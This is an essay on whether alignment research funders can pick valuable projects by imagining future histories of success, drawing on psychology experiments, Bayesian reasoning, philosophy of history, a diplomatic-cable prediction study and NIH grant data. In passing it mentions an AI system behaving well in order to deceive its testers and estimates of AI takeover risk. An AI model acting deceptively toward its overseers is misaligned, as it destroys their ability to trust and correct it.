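This may explain why students in the study by Keysor and colleagues who explained how an IT department's plan had succeeded became no more confident in it than students who did an unrelated task, while explaining an Expos victory raised its judged chance by 23 points. Someone who reads a plan may already be thinking of why it would work, because the plan is an argument that it will. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans were considering seven teams and had no special reason to focus on the Expos. The funder hasn't yet chosen between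 her two projects, so she is more like the baseball fans. If this explanation is right, imagining that one project succeeded is likely to inflate her opinion of it.

This remedy did not always work in Koriat and colleagues' experiments. People who gave one reason for and one reason against their answer did not improve significantly, and giving both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help either in a follow-up. The reason against was often secondary to the reason in favour, such as a doubt about whether that reason was true. A funder who does a quick success frame and a quick premortem on the same project may get similar objections. She might write that engineers used interpretability tools to find hidden goals in a model, and then object only that the tools could be slow, without asking whether the whole approach was mistaken.

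The funder most needs discrimination, the ability to tell better projects from worse ones. In the first experiment, people felt surer of an answer when they had given strong reasons for it, but the strength of the reasons against it made almost no difference. Writing down objections seems to have made people more cautious in general, while they were still surest of the answers with the best supporting arguments. If funders behave the same way, listing objections to twenty projects could make their average confidence more accurate but leave their ranking of the projects mostly unchanged.

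Explaining a different outcome addresses the order more directly. After explaining an Expos victory, some of Hirt and Markman's participants also explained a victory by another team. The table shows the average chance that each group then gave the Expos.

| What people explained | Judged chance of the Expos winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
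| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Cardinals and the Cubs were reasonable contenders, and explaining a win by either of them removed most or all of the effect. The Marlins were a brand-new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining a win by them hardly reduced it. So the alternative has to be plausible. If the funder tests her enthusiasm for interpretability by imagining a future in which an obviously hopeless project mattered instead, she may only feel reassured. She should imagine one in which the behavioural tests mattered a lot and interpretability mattered little.

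Even a good rival explanation at best undid the harm of the first, returning these participants to roughly where they would have been if they had explained nothing. Koriat and colleagues' full lists of reasons did improve on ordinary judgment, but they were about questions that people could partly answer from memory.

Considering a few alternatives can work better than considering many. Roese and Vohs describe experiments in which people explained how a past event could have turned out differently. Thinking of two ways made the actual outcome seem less inevitable than thinking of ten did. Ten are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. The effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than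 two or three alternatives.

The same thing may happen with lists of risks. Jørgensen found that listing more risks can make people more optimistic about a project, possibly because the first few risks come easily and the last few don't. A person who has struggled to find a tenth may conclude that the project is fairly safe. The volunteers who listed all their reasons in Koriat and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem, perhaps because they averaged only about three reasons per question. A premortem runs until nobody has anything to add. If the funder does one on each project, she may end up most confident in the project she knows least about, because she will run out of risks soonest there.

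## Does appearing in an imagined success story show that research is worth funding?

Even if the funder overcame all these biases and pictured a good 2040 as accurately as anyone could, she could still fund the wrong project. When she imagines success and asks which research was part of it, she is estimating how often a research agenda (a line of work with a shared aim and method) appears in futures that go well. But she needs to know how much more likely a good future becomes if she funds that agenda.

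### Two agendas in 200 futures

Suppose there are two research agendas, A and B, and a 50 percent chance that AI goes well. Of 200 possible futures, 100 succeed and 100 fail. Researchers pursue A in 60 of the successes and 58 of the failures, and B in 10 of the successes and 5 of the failures.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that include it | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Failures that include it | 58 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
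| Chance of success with it | 60 of 118, or 51% | 10 of 15, or 67% |
| Chance of success without it | 40 of 82, or 49% | 90 of 185, or 49% |

A appears in six times as many success stories as B, but it is common in good futures mainly because it is common in all futures. Success is hardly more likely with A than without it, while it is 18 percentage points more likely with B than without it.

The funder's mistake is to confuse the probability of the agenda given success with the probability of success given the agenda. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

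odds of success given the agenda = prior odds of success × P(agenda | success) / P(agenda | failure)

The prior odds are 1 to 1, so only the fraction matters. It is 60/58, or about 1.03, for A and 10/5, or 2, for B. Imagining good futures gives the funder only the numerator. To get the denominator, she also has to imagine failures and estimate how often researchers were pursuing the agenda in them.

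She usually won't learn that from a premortem, because an agenda that made no difference in fifteen years won't be on the list of causes. Yet some agendas will be pursued in nearly every future, good or bad. The AI developer Anthropic already names mechanistic interpretability among its research directions in *Core Views on AI Safety*, so a funder who pictures a disastrous 2040 should probably picture interpretability researchers in it.

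### From a correlation to a grant

Even B's 18-point advantage doesn't show that B helps, because it may be that only careful AI companies pursue it. Suppose companies are careful in 60 of the 200 futures, and 40 of those 60 succeed because careful companies also delay risky releases. They pursue B in 15 of the 60, and 10 of those 15 succeed. Nobody pursues B in the other 45, and 30 of those succeed. The success rate in careful futures is two thirds with or without B, so B makes no difference in this example, which is consistent with every number in the table.

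Judging research by whether it appears in success stories can also undervalue it. If companies turn to an agenda only once their systems start to misbehave, the agenda may be more common in failures than in successes even though it helps, just as fire engines are more common outside houses that burn down.

A grant also rarely decides whether an agenda exists. Suppose B raises the chance of success by 18 points, and the funder's money makes it 10 points more likely that anyone pursues B. The grant then raises the chance of success by 1.8 points. Researchers already pursue A in 59 percent of futures, so even if A caused its entire 2-point gap, a grant that guaranteed that someone would pursue A would add less than 1 point. Most grants to a popular agenda only add a few people to a field that already has many, and the table doesn't show what a few more people would achieve.

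### What an imagined historian knows

A defender of the history-book test could reply that historians judge what caused what rather than just listing the research that was going on, so a competent historian of 2040 would see that A had made little difference and barely mention it. A real historian might do that, but the imagined one has no records that the funder hasn't seen, and can only repeat what the funder already believes about A.

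In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, that makes this more precise. It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as:

Cr₀(X | Cr₁(X) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is a person's credence now, Cr₁ is her credence later, and X is any claim. If she supposes that she will later be 70 percent confident in X, then on that supposition she should be 70 percent confident in it now. Her present credence should therefore equal her expected future credence, which is the average of the credences she might later hold, weighted by how likely she is to hold each.

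For example, suppose the funder thinks the interpretability project has a 30 percent chance of mattering, and she is waiting for an independent review. A favourable review would raise her estimate to 50 percent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 20. To be consistent, she must think a favourable review has a one-in-three chance, since a third of 50 plus two thirds of 20 is 30. If she thought the two reviews were equally likely, her estimate should already be 35 percent, the average of 50 and 20. She can expect the review to change her estimate, but not to raise it on average.

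Imagining a favourable review, however vividly, doesn't change any of these numbers, because her 30 percent already allows for that possibility. The same is true of imagining the historian's chapter on interpretability. The chapter would be strong evidence if it were real, but she has already averaged over the possibility that it will be written.

Van Fraassen's original argument was that someone who violates Reflection will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. Suppose the funder thinks there is an even chance that she will be 70 percent confident in a project next year, but that if she is, the project will really have only a 50 percent chance of success. She sells a bookmaker, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the project succeeds, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 70 percent. If she does reach it, she will think $70 is a fair price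 and buy the ticket back, losing $20. She also accepts a side bet at even odds, in which she wins $10 if she reaches 70 percent and loses $10 if she doesn't. Between the two bets, she loses $10 whether or not she reaches 70 percent.

Briggs argues that real people should often violate the principle anyway. One counterexample, from David Christensen, involves a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it shouldn't conclude she will be able to fly. In another, from Patrick Maher, you know that an eloquent magician will persuade you that he knows how a coin landed, whether or not he does. Briggs concludes that Reflection applies only to people who are certain they will respond correctly to true evidence. For everyone else, the losing bets show self-doubt rather than inconsistency. Van Fraassen (1995) kept the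 principle, generalised it and answered critics who had mostly raised cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

Briggs's exception does not justify relying on imagined hindsight. The funder can predict that writing a history in which interpretability mattered will raise her estimate through the explanation effect, without giving her any evidence. Her case is milder than that of the person about to take LSQ, but she has no more reason to adopt the higher estimate than that person has to adopt the belief the drug will cause.

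The best reply is that real people aren't coherent. Reflection describes someone who has taken account of everything she knows, and nobody has done that. The funder may believe that companies skip safety checks that delay a release, and also that the interpretability team's method takes weeks to run, without connecting the two. Picturing engineers in 2035 trying to use the method before a launch could make her notice the problem. Her estimate would then improve without any new evidence, just as someone can learn from working out a sum when she already has the numbers.

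This reply is right. If the exercise helped her retrieve or organise what she knew, she should be able to name the fact or argument she had overlooked. She should go back to her old estimate if she can only say that the good future felt convincing.

### Someone else might have found it

Even a real history book could overstate how much difference a discovery made, because researchers often find the same thing independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. It also mentions a 1922 list by Ogburn and Thomas of nearly 150 such cases.

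The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists, historians, lawyers and many others had been noticing them for a century and a half. He went further and hypothesized that discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples", and that the ones that need a special explanation are those that only one person makes (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of Merton's better pieces of evidence. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This is close to the experiment a funder would want, since it shows what happened when other scientists didn't have his work. It doesn't show how long the discoveries were delayed because his work was unknown.

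A list of multiples also can't show how common they are, because its compilers look only for discoveries made more than once. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using citation data. They started with 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that had displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They then looked for papers that had displaced the same predecessor. In 1953, for example, Watson and Crick's paper and one by Franklin and Gosling both rejected Pauling and Corey's triple-helix model of DNA. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples, and that biology would still have advanced if Franklin's version had become the standard one.

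Their method is better at finding rival papers than identical discoveries, because two papers can displace the same predecessor by solving different parts of a problem. The researchers checked whether disruptive papers stay close to the work they displace, and found that 62 percent share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 percent expected by chance. But a field in this check can be as broad as molecular biology.

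They also found that multiples are spread very unevenly, with a few predecessors displaced many times. If alignment research is similar, some projects have many potential substitutes and others have hardly any. The funder finds prominent projects easiest to picture in a history book, but she should also expect them to have more substitutes, because prominent problems attract more people.

Li and colleagues still think that funding matters, because it shapes how and when breakthroughs happen. In alignment, timing could account for most of a breakthrough's value. A result about the structure of DNA would still have been useful three years later, but a method for catching deception in an AI system may be nearly useless if it arrives three years after companies have released the system it was meant for. Credit may therefore be a less exaggerated measure of the difference a project made in alignment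 than in biology, at least when rivals would have finished too late. To judge whether they would have, a funder has to estimate how long the next team would have taken, which historians seldom have reason to work out.

### Steps not taken

Some contributions leave historians almost nothing to write about. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, described one in a comment on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed what was holding language models back, such as having nowhere to write out intermediate steps. The members thought they had found several easy ways to make AI more capable, so they published nothing about them and continued their theoretical work. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit wrote. Kulveit thinks ACS might have become bigger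 and more famous if it had pursued these ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money for the next few years.

Another commenter answered that anyone can claim not to have done something. A third suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of an idea, then revealing the idea once other people had found it. That would prove when a group had the idea, but someone else objected that it is much harder to prove the group had a good version of it.

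Merton's hypothesis also applies to withholding ideas. Keeping an idea secret, like publishing one, matters only to the extent that it affects how soon other people get it. Other developers soon let their models reason in writing, so ACS's silence probably delayed them very little.

In the essay, Ngo writes mostly about harmful research and argues that people working on alignment at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped speed up AI development. RLHF is one of the main examples, though a disputed one. If an agenda does make disaster more likely, many of the futures it harms will be failures, so a funder who pictures only good futures will overlook them.

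But the essay also gives a reason to be wary of counterfactual reasoning. There are many ways the future could go and the past could have gone, so people can usually find a scenario in which their favourite research made the difference. Historians who assign credit are at least constrained by what happened. It is better for a funder to ask what difference each project would make than who will get the credit, but that question also gives her more freedom to reach the answer she wants.

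### Futures with no historian

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to write a history of it. The history-book test therefore leaves out some of the futures that the funder most wants to prevent, and the futures it includes are not typical of the ones it leaves out.

Suppose alignment turns out to be easy in 50 of 100 possible futures and hard in the other 50. Without extra research, 45 of the easy futures and 5 of the hard ones go well, so 90 percent of the success stories come from futures where alignment was easy. A funder can pay for an agenda that would save 2 more of the easy futures, or one that would save 5 more of the hard ones. The second does more than twice as much good. But if she paid for both, and engineers in every easy future routinely used the first agenda's methods, that agenda would appear in all 47 success stories from easy futures, while the second would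 have decided the outcome in only 5 futures.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, recommends almost the opposite of the history-book test. Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where engineers can try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, so researchers should concentrate on worlds where that process breaks down. This could happen because an AI system behaves well to deceive its testers, or because the damage takes too long to appear. For example, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

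This argument has a limit, because alignment could also be so hard that research wouldn't prevent disaster. *Different senses of alignment by default* proposes scoring an intervention in each possible world by multiplying the probability of that world, the value of the intervention there, and its tractability. It argues that the "affectable" worlds, where people's choices matter most, lie in the middle, where alignment is neither automatic nor hopeless. Greenblatt (2025) also favours the middle in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which compares five plans that assume different amounts of effort to prevent disaster. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious plan and 75 percent under the least, and recommends working mainly on the third and fourth.

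*continue working on hard alignment don't give up* (2023) uses much the same calculation to defend work on hard worlds, arguing that they are likely enough and that its author has a plan that might work there. People who agree on the method still disagree about where to work because they put different numbers into it, and evidence hasn't settled which numbers are right. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers whether alignment is as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics, and argues that researchers have little evidence to rule out the Apollo level.

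### Planning for worlds that can be won

Some people recommend assuming success on purpose. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish argues for this using the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind should work out which cards (her "outs") could still win her the game, and play as though she will draw one, even if she probably won't. She will lose with any other draw whatever she does, so those draws shouldn't affect her choice.

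The arithmetic is sound and gives the same answer as weighting every world. A future that is lost with or without the grant adds nothing to the grant's value, so the funder can ignore it. For the same reason, she can ignore a future that goes well either way. That leaves the outs, the futures where her choice decides the result, which are a much smaller group than the futures that end well. The history-book test also counts the futures that go well either way, and those may be most of the futures she imagines.

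Ladish also warns against assuming whatever is comfortable. If a good outcome requires several things to go right, a researcher can reasonably work on one of them even if she doubts the others will. That is different from assuming alignment is easy just because she has no plan for the case where it is hard.

Several commenters objected that a *Magic* player knows her own deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't thought of. Similarly, Ngo says in a footnote that research aimed at easy worlds can interfere with efforts to improve things in harder ones.

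Each added assumption also makes it less likely that all of them hold. If the funder makes three convenient assumptions, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being true, she is planning for less than 3 percent of futures. Even assumptions that look safe become risky when a plan needs many of them. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* counts eight conditions that must all hold for one of Google's plans to work. If each had an independent 90 percent chance, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time. This risk is hard to see in an imagined history of success, where every condition has already held. The essay recommends plans that can still work another way when a condition fails.

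The funder does better to weight all the worlds, even with rough numbers. Planning for winnable worlds makes most sense for someone who has poor odds and knows what could still save her, and the funder, who is comparing two projects, doesn't know that. She can write down her guesses, vary them, and see whether her choice changes. Suppose, in the earlier example, that she thinks 80 of the 100 futures are easy and each agenda saves the same share of its kind of future as before. The first agenda now saves 3.2 futures and the second saves 2, so her ranking reverses. The two agendas tie when about 71 of the 100 futures are easy, so she only needs to judge whether the number of easy futures is above or below that.

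## Can people tell at the time what historians will later call important?

The history-book test also requires the funder to guess correctly what historians will write. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that nobody could know this in advance, however much they knew about the present. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this claim on nearly two million diplomatic cables. Cables that seemed important at the time were much more likely than others to interest historians later, but almost none of them did.

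### The ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. Suppose the chronicler is at work in 1618, when rebels in Prague throw two imperial governors out of a castle window. The argument then goes like this:

1. The chronicler's record of that day is complete. It covers who fell, how far, and what everyone in the room was thinking.
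2. Historians care about the event mainly because it set off the Thirty Years War.
3. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true only if the war lasts until 1648, which in 1618 hasn't happened yet.
4. So the chronicler can't write that sentence, and more information about 1618 wouldn't help, because the chronicler already has all of it.

Danto called sentences of this kind narrative sentences. Kuukkanen explains in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that they describe one event by referring to a later one, so people can formulate them only in retrospect. The example closest to research, which Roth (2012) takes from Danto in *The Pasts*, is that Aristarchus anticipated in 270 BC the theory that Copernicus published in 1543. No contemporary of Aristarchus could have said this. The funder is also imagining a narrative sentence when she imagines a historian writing that an interpretability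 project led to some technique of the 2030s.

Haddock points out in *Danto's Dialectic* that a reader could learn more from the chronicle than it seems. By 1648 it includes the whole Thirty Years' War, so someone reading it then could connect the war to the 1618 defenestration in Prague. Only the newest entries are missing their consequences. This helps historians somewhat, but the funder deals only with the newest entries.

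Haddock also distinguishes knowing what follows an event from living after it. Danto shows that an event's significance depends on later events, but he would need a further argument to show that nobody can foresee them. An observer in 1618 could have given a long war a 30 percent chance. The funder only needs reasonable odds, and Danto's argument doesn't settle how good hers can be. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, goes further, arguing that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them and so establishes only something trivial. That may be right as philosophy, but the funder still wants to know about those relations, because she cares what her grant will lead to.

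*What did Danto show?* gives two reasons an event's significance may be hidden. The future may be unsettled, as it was in 1618, or people may lack the concepts they need. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the plain signs that a glacier had shaped the valley. Astronomers also photographed black holes before anyone knew what a black hole was.

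The lack of concepts is a serious problem for the history-book test because the imagined historian has only the funder's concepts. If a good 2040 depends on a kind of safety technique that nobody has thought of yet, the funder can't imagine a chapter that names it. *What did Danto show?* concludes that this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations must wait, and current research is usually how people arrive at new concepts. But the funder has to choose now and can't wait for an explanation as a historian can.

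### Events that seem historic at once

The obvious objection to Danto is that people recognise some events as historic immediately. Risi and colleagues mention the moon landing, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the discovery of DNA's structure. They also note that within days of the storming of the Bastille, people saw it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, though its effect on ideas of sovereignty took many years to develop.

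But this list contains only successes. A web search by the researchers found more than 100 uses of the phrase "historic moment" per month, and most of those moments will presumably not make the history books. The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, described "a kind of narcissism of the present" in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019). Measuring how well people recognise important events requires counting the false alarms and misses as well as the hits.

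Ideally, experts would rate every event as it happened, and other experts would rate the same events decades later. That would take too long, so the researchers looked for an archive that already contained both kinds of judgment.

### Two million cables

The study covered 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most were about routine matters such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, professional historians compiled *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official series that by law must give a thorough and accurate account of American foreign policy. The historians included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 percent. The series is a fair stand-in for the funder's history book.

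Risi and colleagues estimated how important each cable seemed at the time from 22 pieces of information attached to it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and decided how much each piece should count. A cable gained points if its author had marked it secret or "eyes only", or had labeled it "Cherokee", meaning that the president or secretary of state should see it. It lost points if the author had tagged it routine.

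Nobody asked the diplomats what historians would think. A diplomat might mark a cable urgent because someone had to act that night, even if the matter would be over within days. The score therefore measures attention at the time, which is only part of what a forecast would use. Still, the funder may rely on something similar, since widely discussed research is the easiest to picture in a history book.

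Of the ten highest-scoring cables, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. The highest-scoring cables were about four percentage points more likely to enter the series than the lowest-scoring ones. That is a big advantage when the average chance is under a tenth of a percentage point, but even the top cables were unlikely to be chosen. The diplomats seem to have known which events mattered, but not which cables about them historians would print. Similarly, a funder could be right that interpretability will matter and still fund the wrong team.

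### Precision, recall and rarity

To turn the score into a prediction, the researchers set a cut-off and flagged every cable above it. They then used three measures:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians selected, and recall is the share of selected cables that the score had flagged. F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low.

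Risi and colleagues calculated the best F1 the score could reach on the full archive and on smaller samples. Each sample contained all 1,723 selected cables and some randomly chosen unselected ones. For comparison, the last column shows the F1 from flagging every cable.

| Unselected cables for each selected one | Best F1 of the score | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
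| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (full archive) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The same score looks excellent on the balanced sample and terrible on the full archive. Suppose it flags 80 percent of the cables that historians will select and 10 percent of the others. With 100 cables of each kind, it has 80 hits and 10 false alarms, so its precision is 89 percent and its F1 is 0.84. With 5,000 unselected cables, it still has 80 hits but 500 false alarms, so precision falls to 14 percent and F1 to 0.24. With 113,200 unselected cables, roughly the proportion in the full archive, it has 11,320 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.01.

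The score discriminates equally well throughout, because the chance that a selected cable outscores an unselected one doesn't change. A stricter cut-off would reduce the fall in F1 but couldn't prevent it. The same thing happens to a medical test for a rare disease. So the drop from 0.86 to 0.05 alone is not evidence that history is especially unpredictable. In the table, the score's advantage over flagging everything is greatest on the full archive, where its F1 is more than 25 times as high.

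### A stand-in for the chronicler

Danto's claim covers any observer, however well informed, so the researchers also built a model to stand in for the ideal chronicler. They gave it each cable's labels and a summary of its text as a mixture of 500 topics. They trained it on the 1973–1978 cables and historians' selections from them, then used it to predict which cables historians had selected from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of that year's 321,654 cables, or 0.05 percent.

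| 1979 cables | Perceived importance | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |
| Precision as a multiple of the base rate | 42 | 258 |

The perceived importance score and the model both do far better than picking cables at random, but historians did not choose most of the cables they flag. The score also misses nine out of ten of the cables historians chose. Risi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.14 for the model, about four times the score's F1 on the same cables.

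The two methods make different mistakes. The score's most confident false alarms were almost always secret cables, often marked for urgent or high-level attention, such as reports on sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model relied more on a cable's subject. It ranked "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 percent, although its author had not marked it urgent or restricted its handling.

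But the model gave a very low score to a cable about reviewing a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and administrative, and no other cable like it from those years appears in the series. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. The facts were available in 1979, but later changes in society gave them a significance that little in the labels or the earlier selections would have suggested. The alignment equivalent might be a dull record-keeping project that becomes important because of an unexpected law.

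The methods also found mostly different cables. The score found 17 of the 168 and the model found 27, but only 3 were the same, so together they found 41. Similarly, a funder might learn more from a second judge who looks at different features of a proposal than from one who shares her instincts.

Some of the model's false alarms may not be real errors. Eighty-three of the 173 were about the same subjects as cables that historians selected, and an editor doesn't need to print every cable about one negotiation. Counting those 83 as correct would raise precision to 55 percent, but the model would still miss five out of six selected cables, and its F1 would be 0.24.

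### Was Danto right?

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but also say their results contradict the idea that nothing about history can be predicted. The study supports the second conclusion better than the first. Danto's argument is about what people can know, and a good prediction can still be wrong, so even an F1 of 0.95 wouldn't refute it. A low F1 could also have causes other than the one Danto described.

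One possible cause is that the model is a poor chronicler. It can roughly identify the topics a cable mentions, but it can't follow an argument or tell what people were thinking. On the other hand, it was trained on choices that historians made decades later, which no one in 1979 could have seen. A current language model would process the cables much better, but its training data would also include what happened next.

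The historians' choices may also be partly arbitrary. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who wasn't involved in the study, made this point to Scientific American, noting that inclusion depended on the judgment of a few people. The study doesn't compare their choices with those of a second team of historians working from the same archive with full hindsight. If such a team scored only 0.3 against the first team's choices, the model's 0.14 would look rather good.

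### From cables to proposals

The funder has an easier task than someone searching an archive, because important projects are less rare among her options. Suppose she has a shortlist of 20 proposals, of which 4 will matter. This shortlist is much closer to the balanced sample than to the full archive. If her judgment is as good as the imaginary score that flags 80 percent of the important items and 10 percent of the others, she can expect to flag 3.2 important proposals and 1.6 others, a precision of 67 percent.

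But the balanced sample was also easy because the researchers chose its unselected cables at random. Most of them were routine, such as travel plans, and easy to tell from a report on a revolution. Proposals get onto a shortlist because someone already thinks they are promising, so the funder is more like someone who must say which of two secret, urgent cables about the Iranian Revolution historians will print. If she flags 60 percent of the proposals that won't matter instead of 10 percent, because they all look good, her precision drops to 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for picking from the list at random.

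Which effect is stronger depends on how much the shortlisting has already filtered out. The researchers could estimate this by testing their score only on cables that seemed important at the time, but their published comparisons use random samples.

A rough judgment can still be useful for screening. According to Scientific American, when the researchers tuned their model to miss fewer important cables, it discarded 96 percent of all cables and kept 80 percent of those historians had selected. At those rates, the 1979 cables would be cut to about 12,900, of which historians had selected about 134, or roughly 1 in 96. That list would be useful to an archivist, because reading a cable takes a few minutes. A funder could use a similarly rough method to decide which proposals to read closely, but not which ones to fund.

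Other differences make her task harder. A cable usually reports something that has happened, but a proposal describes work that nobody has done, so she must predict both whether the work will succeed and whether its success will matter. She also has nothing like the model's six years of historians' choices, because nobody has written the histories of 2040. And historians may print a cable because it explains an event well, even if sending it changed nothing, so the study measures something closer to credit than to counterfactual contribution. Scientific papers would be a closer comparison, and scientists have overlooked some important papers for years.

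### Testing historians' judgment

The history-book test also assumes that historians are good judges, but few people have tested them. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so with tournaments in "retrodiction", which means predicting what unseen documents will show. The organisers would describe the context of recently released documents, and historians would predict what the documents contain and say how confident they are. The organisers would then score the answers.

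Gill and colleagues report no scores of this kind, and they warn against assuming that historians will do well. They cite a project in which social scientists forecast how things like depression and political polarisation would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and were no more accurate than average Americans. They also cite a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped being an issue in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

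Historians doing well in a tournament would be little evidence that the history-book test works, because guessing what a document contains is different from guessing what will matter. But organisers could adapt the format to compare the history-book test with plain judgment, without waiting years for the results. They could give people who know little about the 1970s a shortlist of old cables that all seemed urgent at the time, and check the picks from both methods against the editors' actual choices.

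## How well have science funders picked research that later mattered?

Grant reviewers score how significant proposed work is likely to be. They rarely imagine a future history, but their scoring is the closest thing to the history-book test that has a long record. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out that they have to forecast, while journal reviewers judge finished work. Grant reviewers seem fairly good at spotting weak proposals but only a little better than chance at ranking the good ones, which is what funders mostly need them to do.

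### What a better score is worth

The best data come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes how NIH scores proposals. Three reviewers read each application, and a committee discusses the half they rate best. Committee members then score each application's likely impact, and NIH converts their average score into a percentile, the share of applications that did at least as well. A percentile of 5 therefore means the top 5 percent.

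Li and Agha (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the research later produced. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports their finding that a score one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents. The association remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' past publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were not just rewarding strong CVs.

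Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. The scores' discrimination between the more-cited and less-cited halves was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even among the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations.

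Both results can be true. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants that scored better by one percentile point received 9.6 more citations on average, so a ten-point difference corresponded to nearly 100 citations, and the median grant received about 128. An agency that makes thousands of awards should want that advantage. But grants with the same score differed by far more than 100 citations, so the average is little help in predicting which of two grants will do better. The funder is choosing between only two projects, so the discrimination of 0.54 is more relevant to her.

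### Restricted range and the choice of outcome

The two analyses also differ because of restricted range. A test looks weak if researchers follow up only the people who did well on it. Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a pilot screening test whose scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent of applicants with the best scores. NIH funded 17 percent of the applications they studied, and 97 percent of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better.

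A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without the restriction:

r = r′ / √(u² + r′²(1 − u²))

Here r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in that group divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For Fang and colleagues' grants, r′ is about 0.09 and u is about 0.19, which gives an r of about 0.4. This is only a rough guess, because it assumes that a percentile point corresponds to the same difference in citations everywhere on the scale, and that citations scatter equally around the trend. Fang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for scores of 2 or better, so the first assumption is doubtful.

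Still, reviewers who are nearly useless at ranking the top fifth of proposals may be decent at judging the full set. That doesn't help a funder much if someone has already removed the weak proposals from her shortlist.

An American stimulus act let NIH's heart institute fund 165 grants that had missed the usual cut-off, alongside 458 that had met it. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. That doesn't prove the groups were equally good, but it fits the idea that scores near the cut-off carry little information.

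How well reviewers seem to do also depends on which outcome is measured. Fang and colleagues calculated discrimination by splitting grants at the median, so a grant with 130 citations counted the same as one with 5,000. If a few huge successes provide most of the value, this split could hide much of the reviewers' skill. Li and Agha found that scores predicted high-impact papers, but Wang cites a study of 6,873 grants from the heart institute in which scores had a discrimination of just 0.52 for whether a grant produced a paper in the top tenth by citations.

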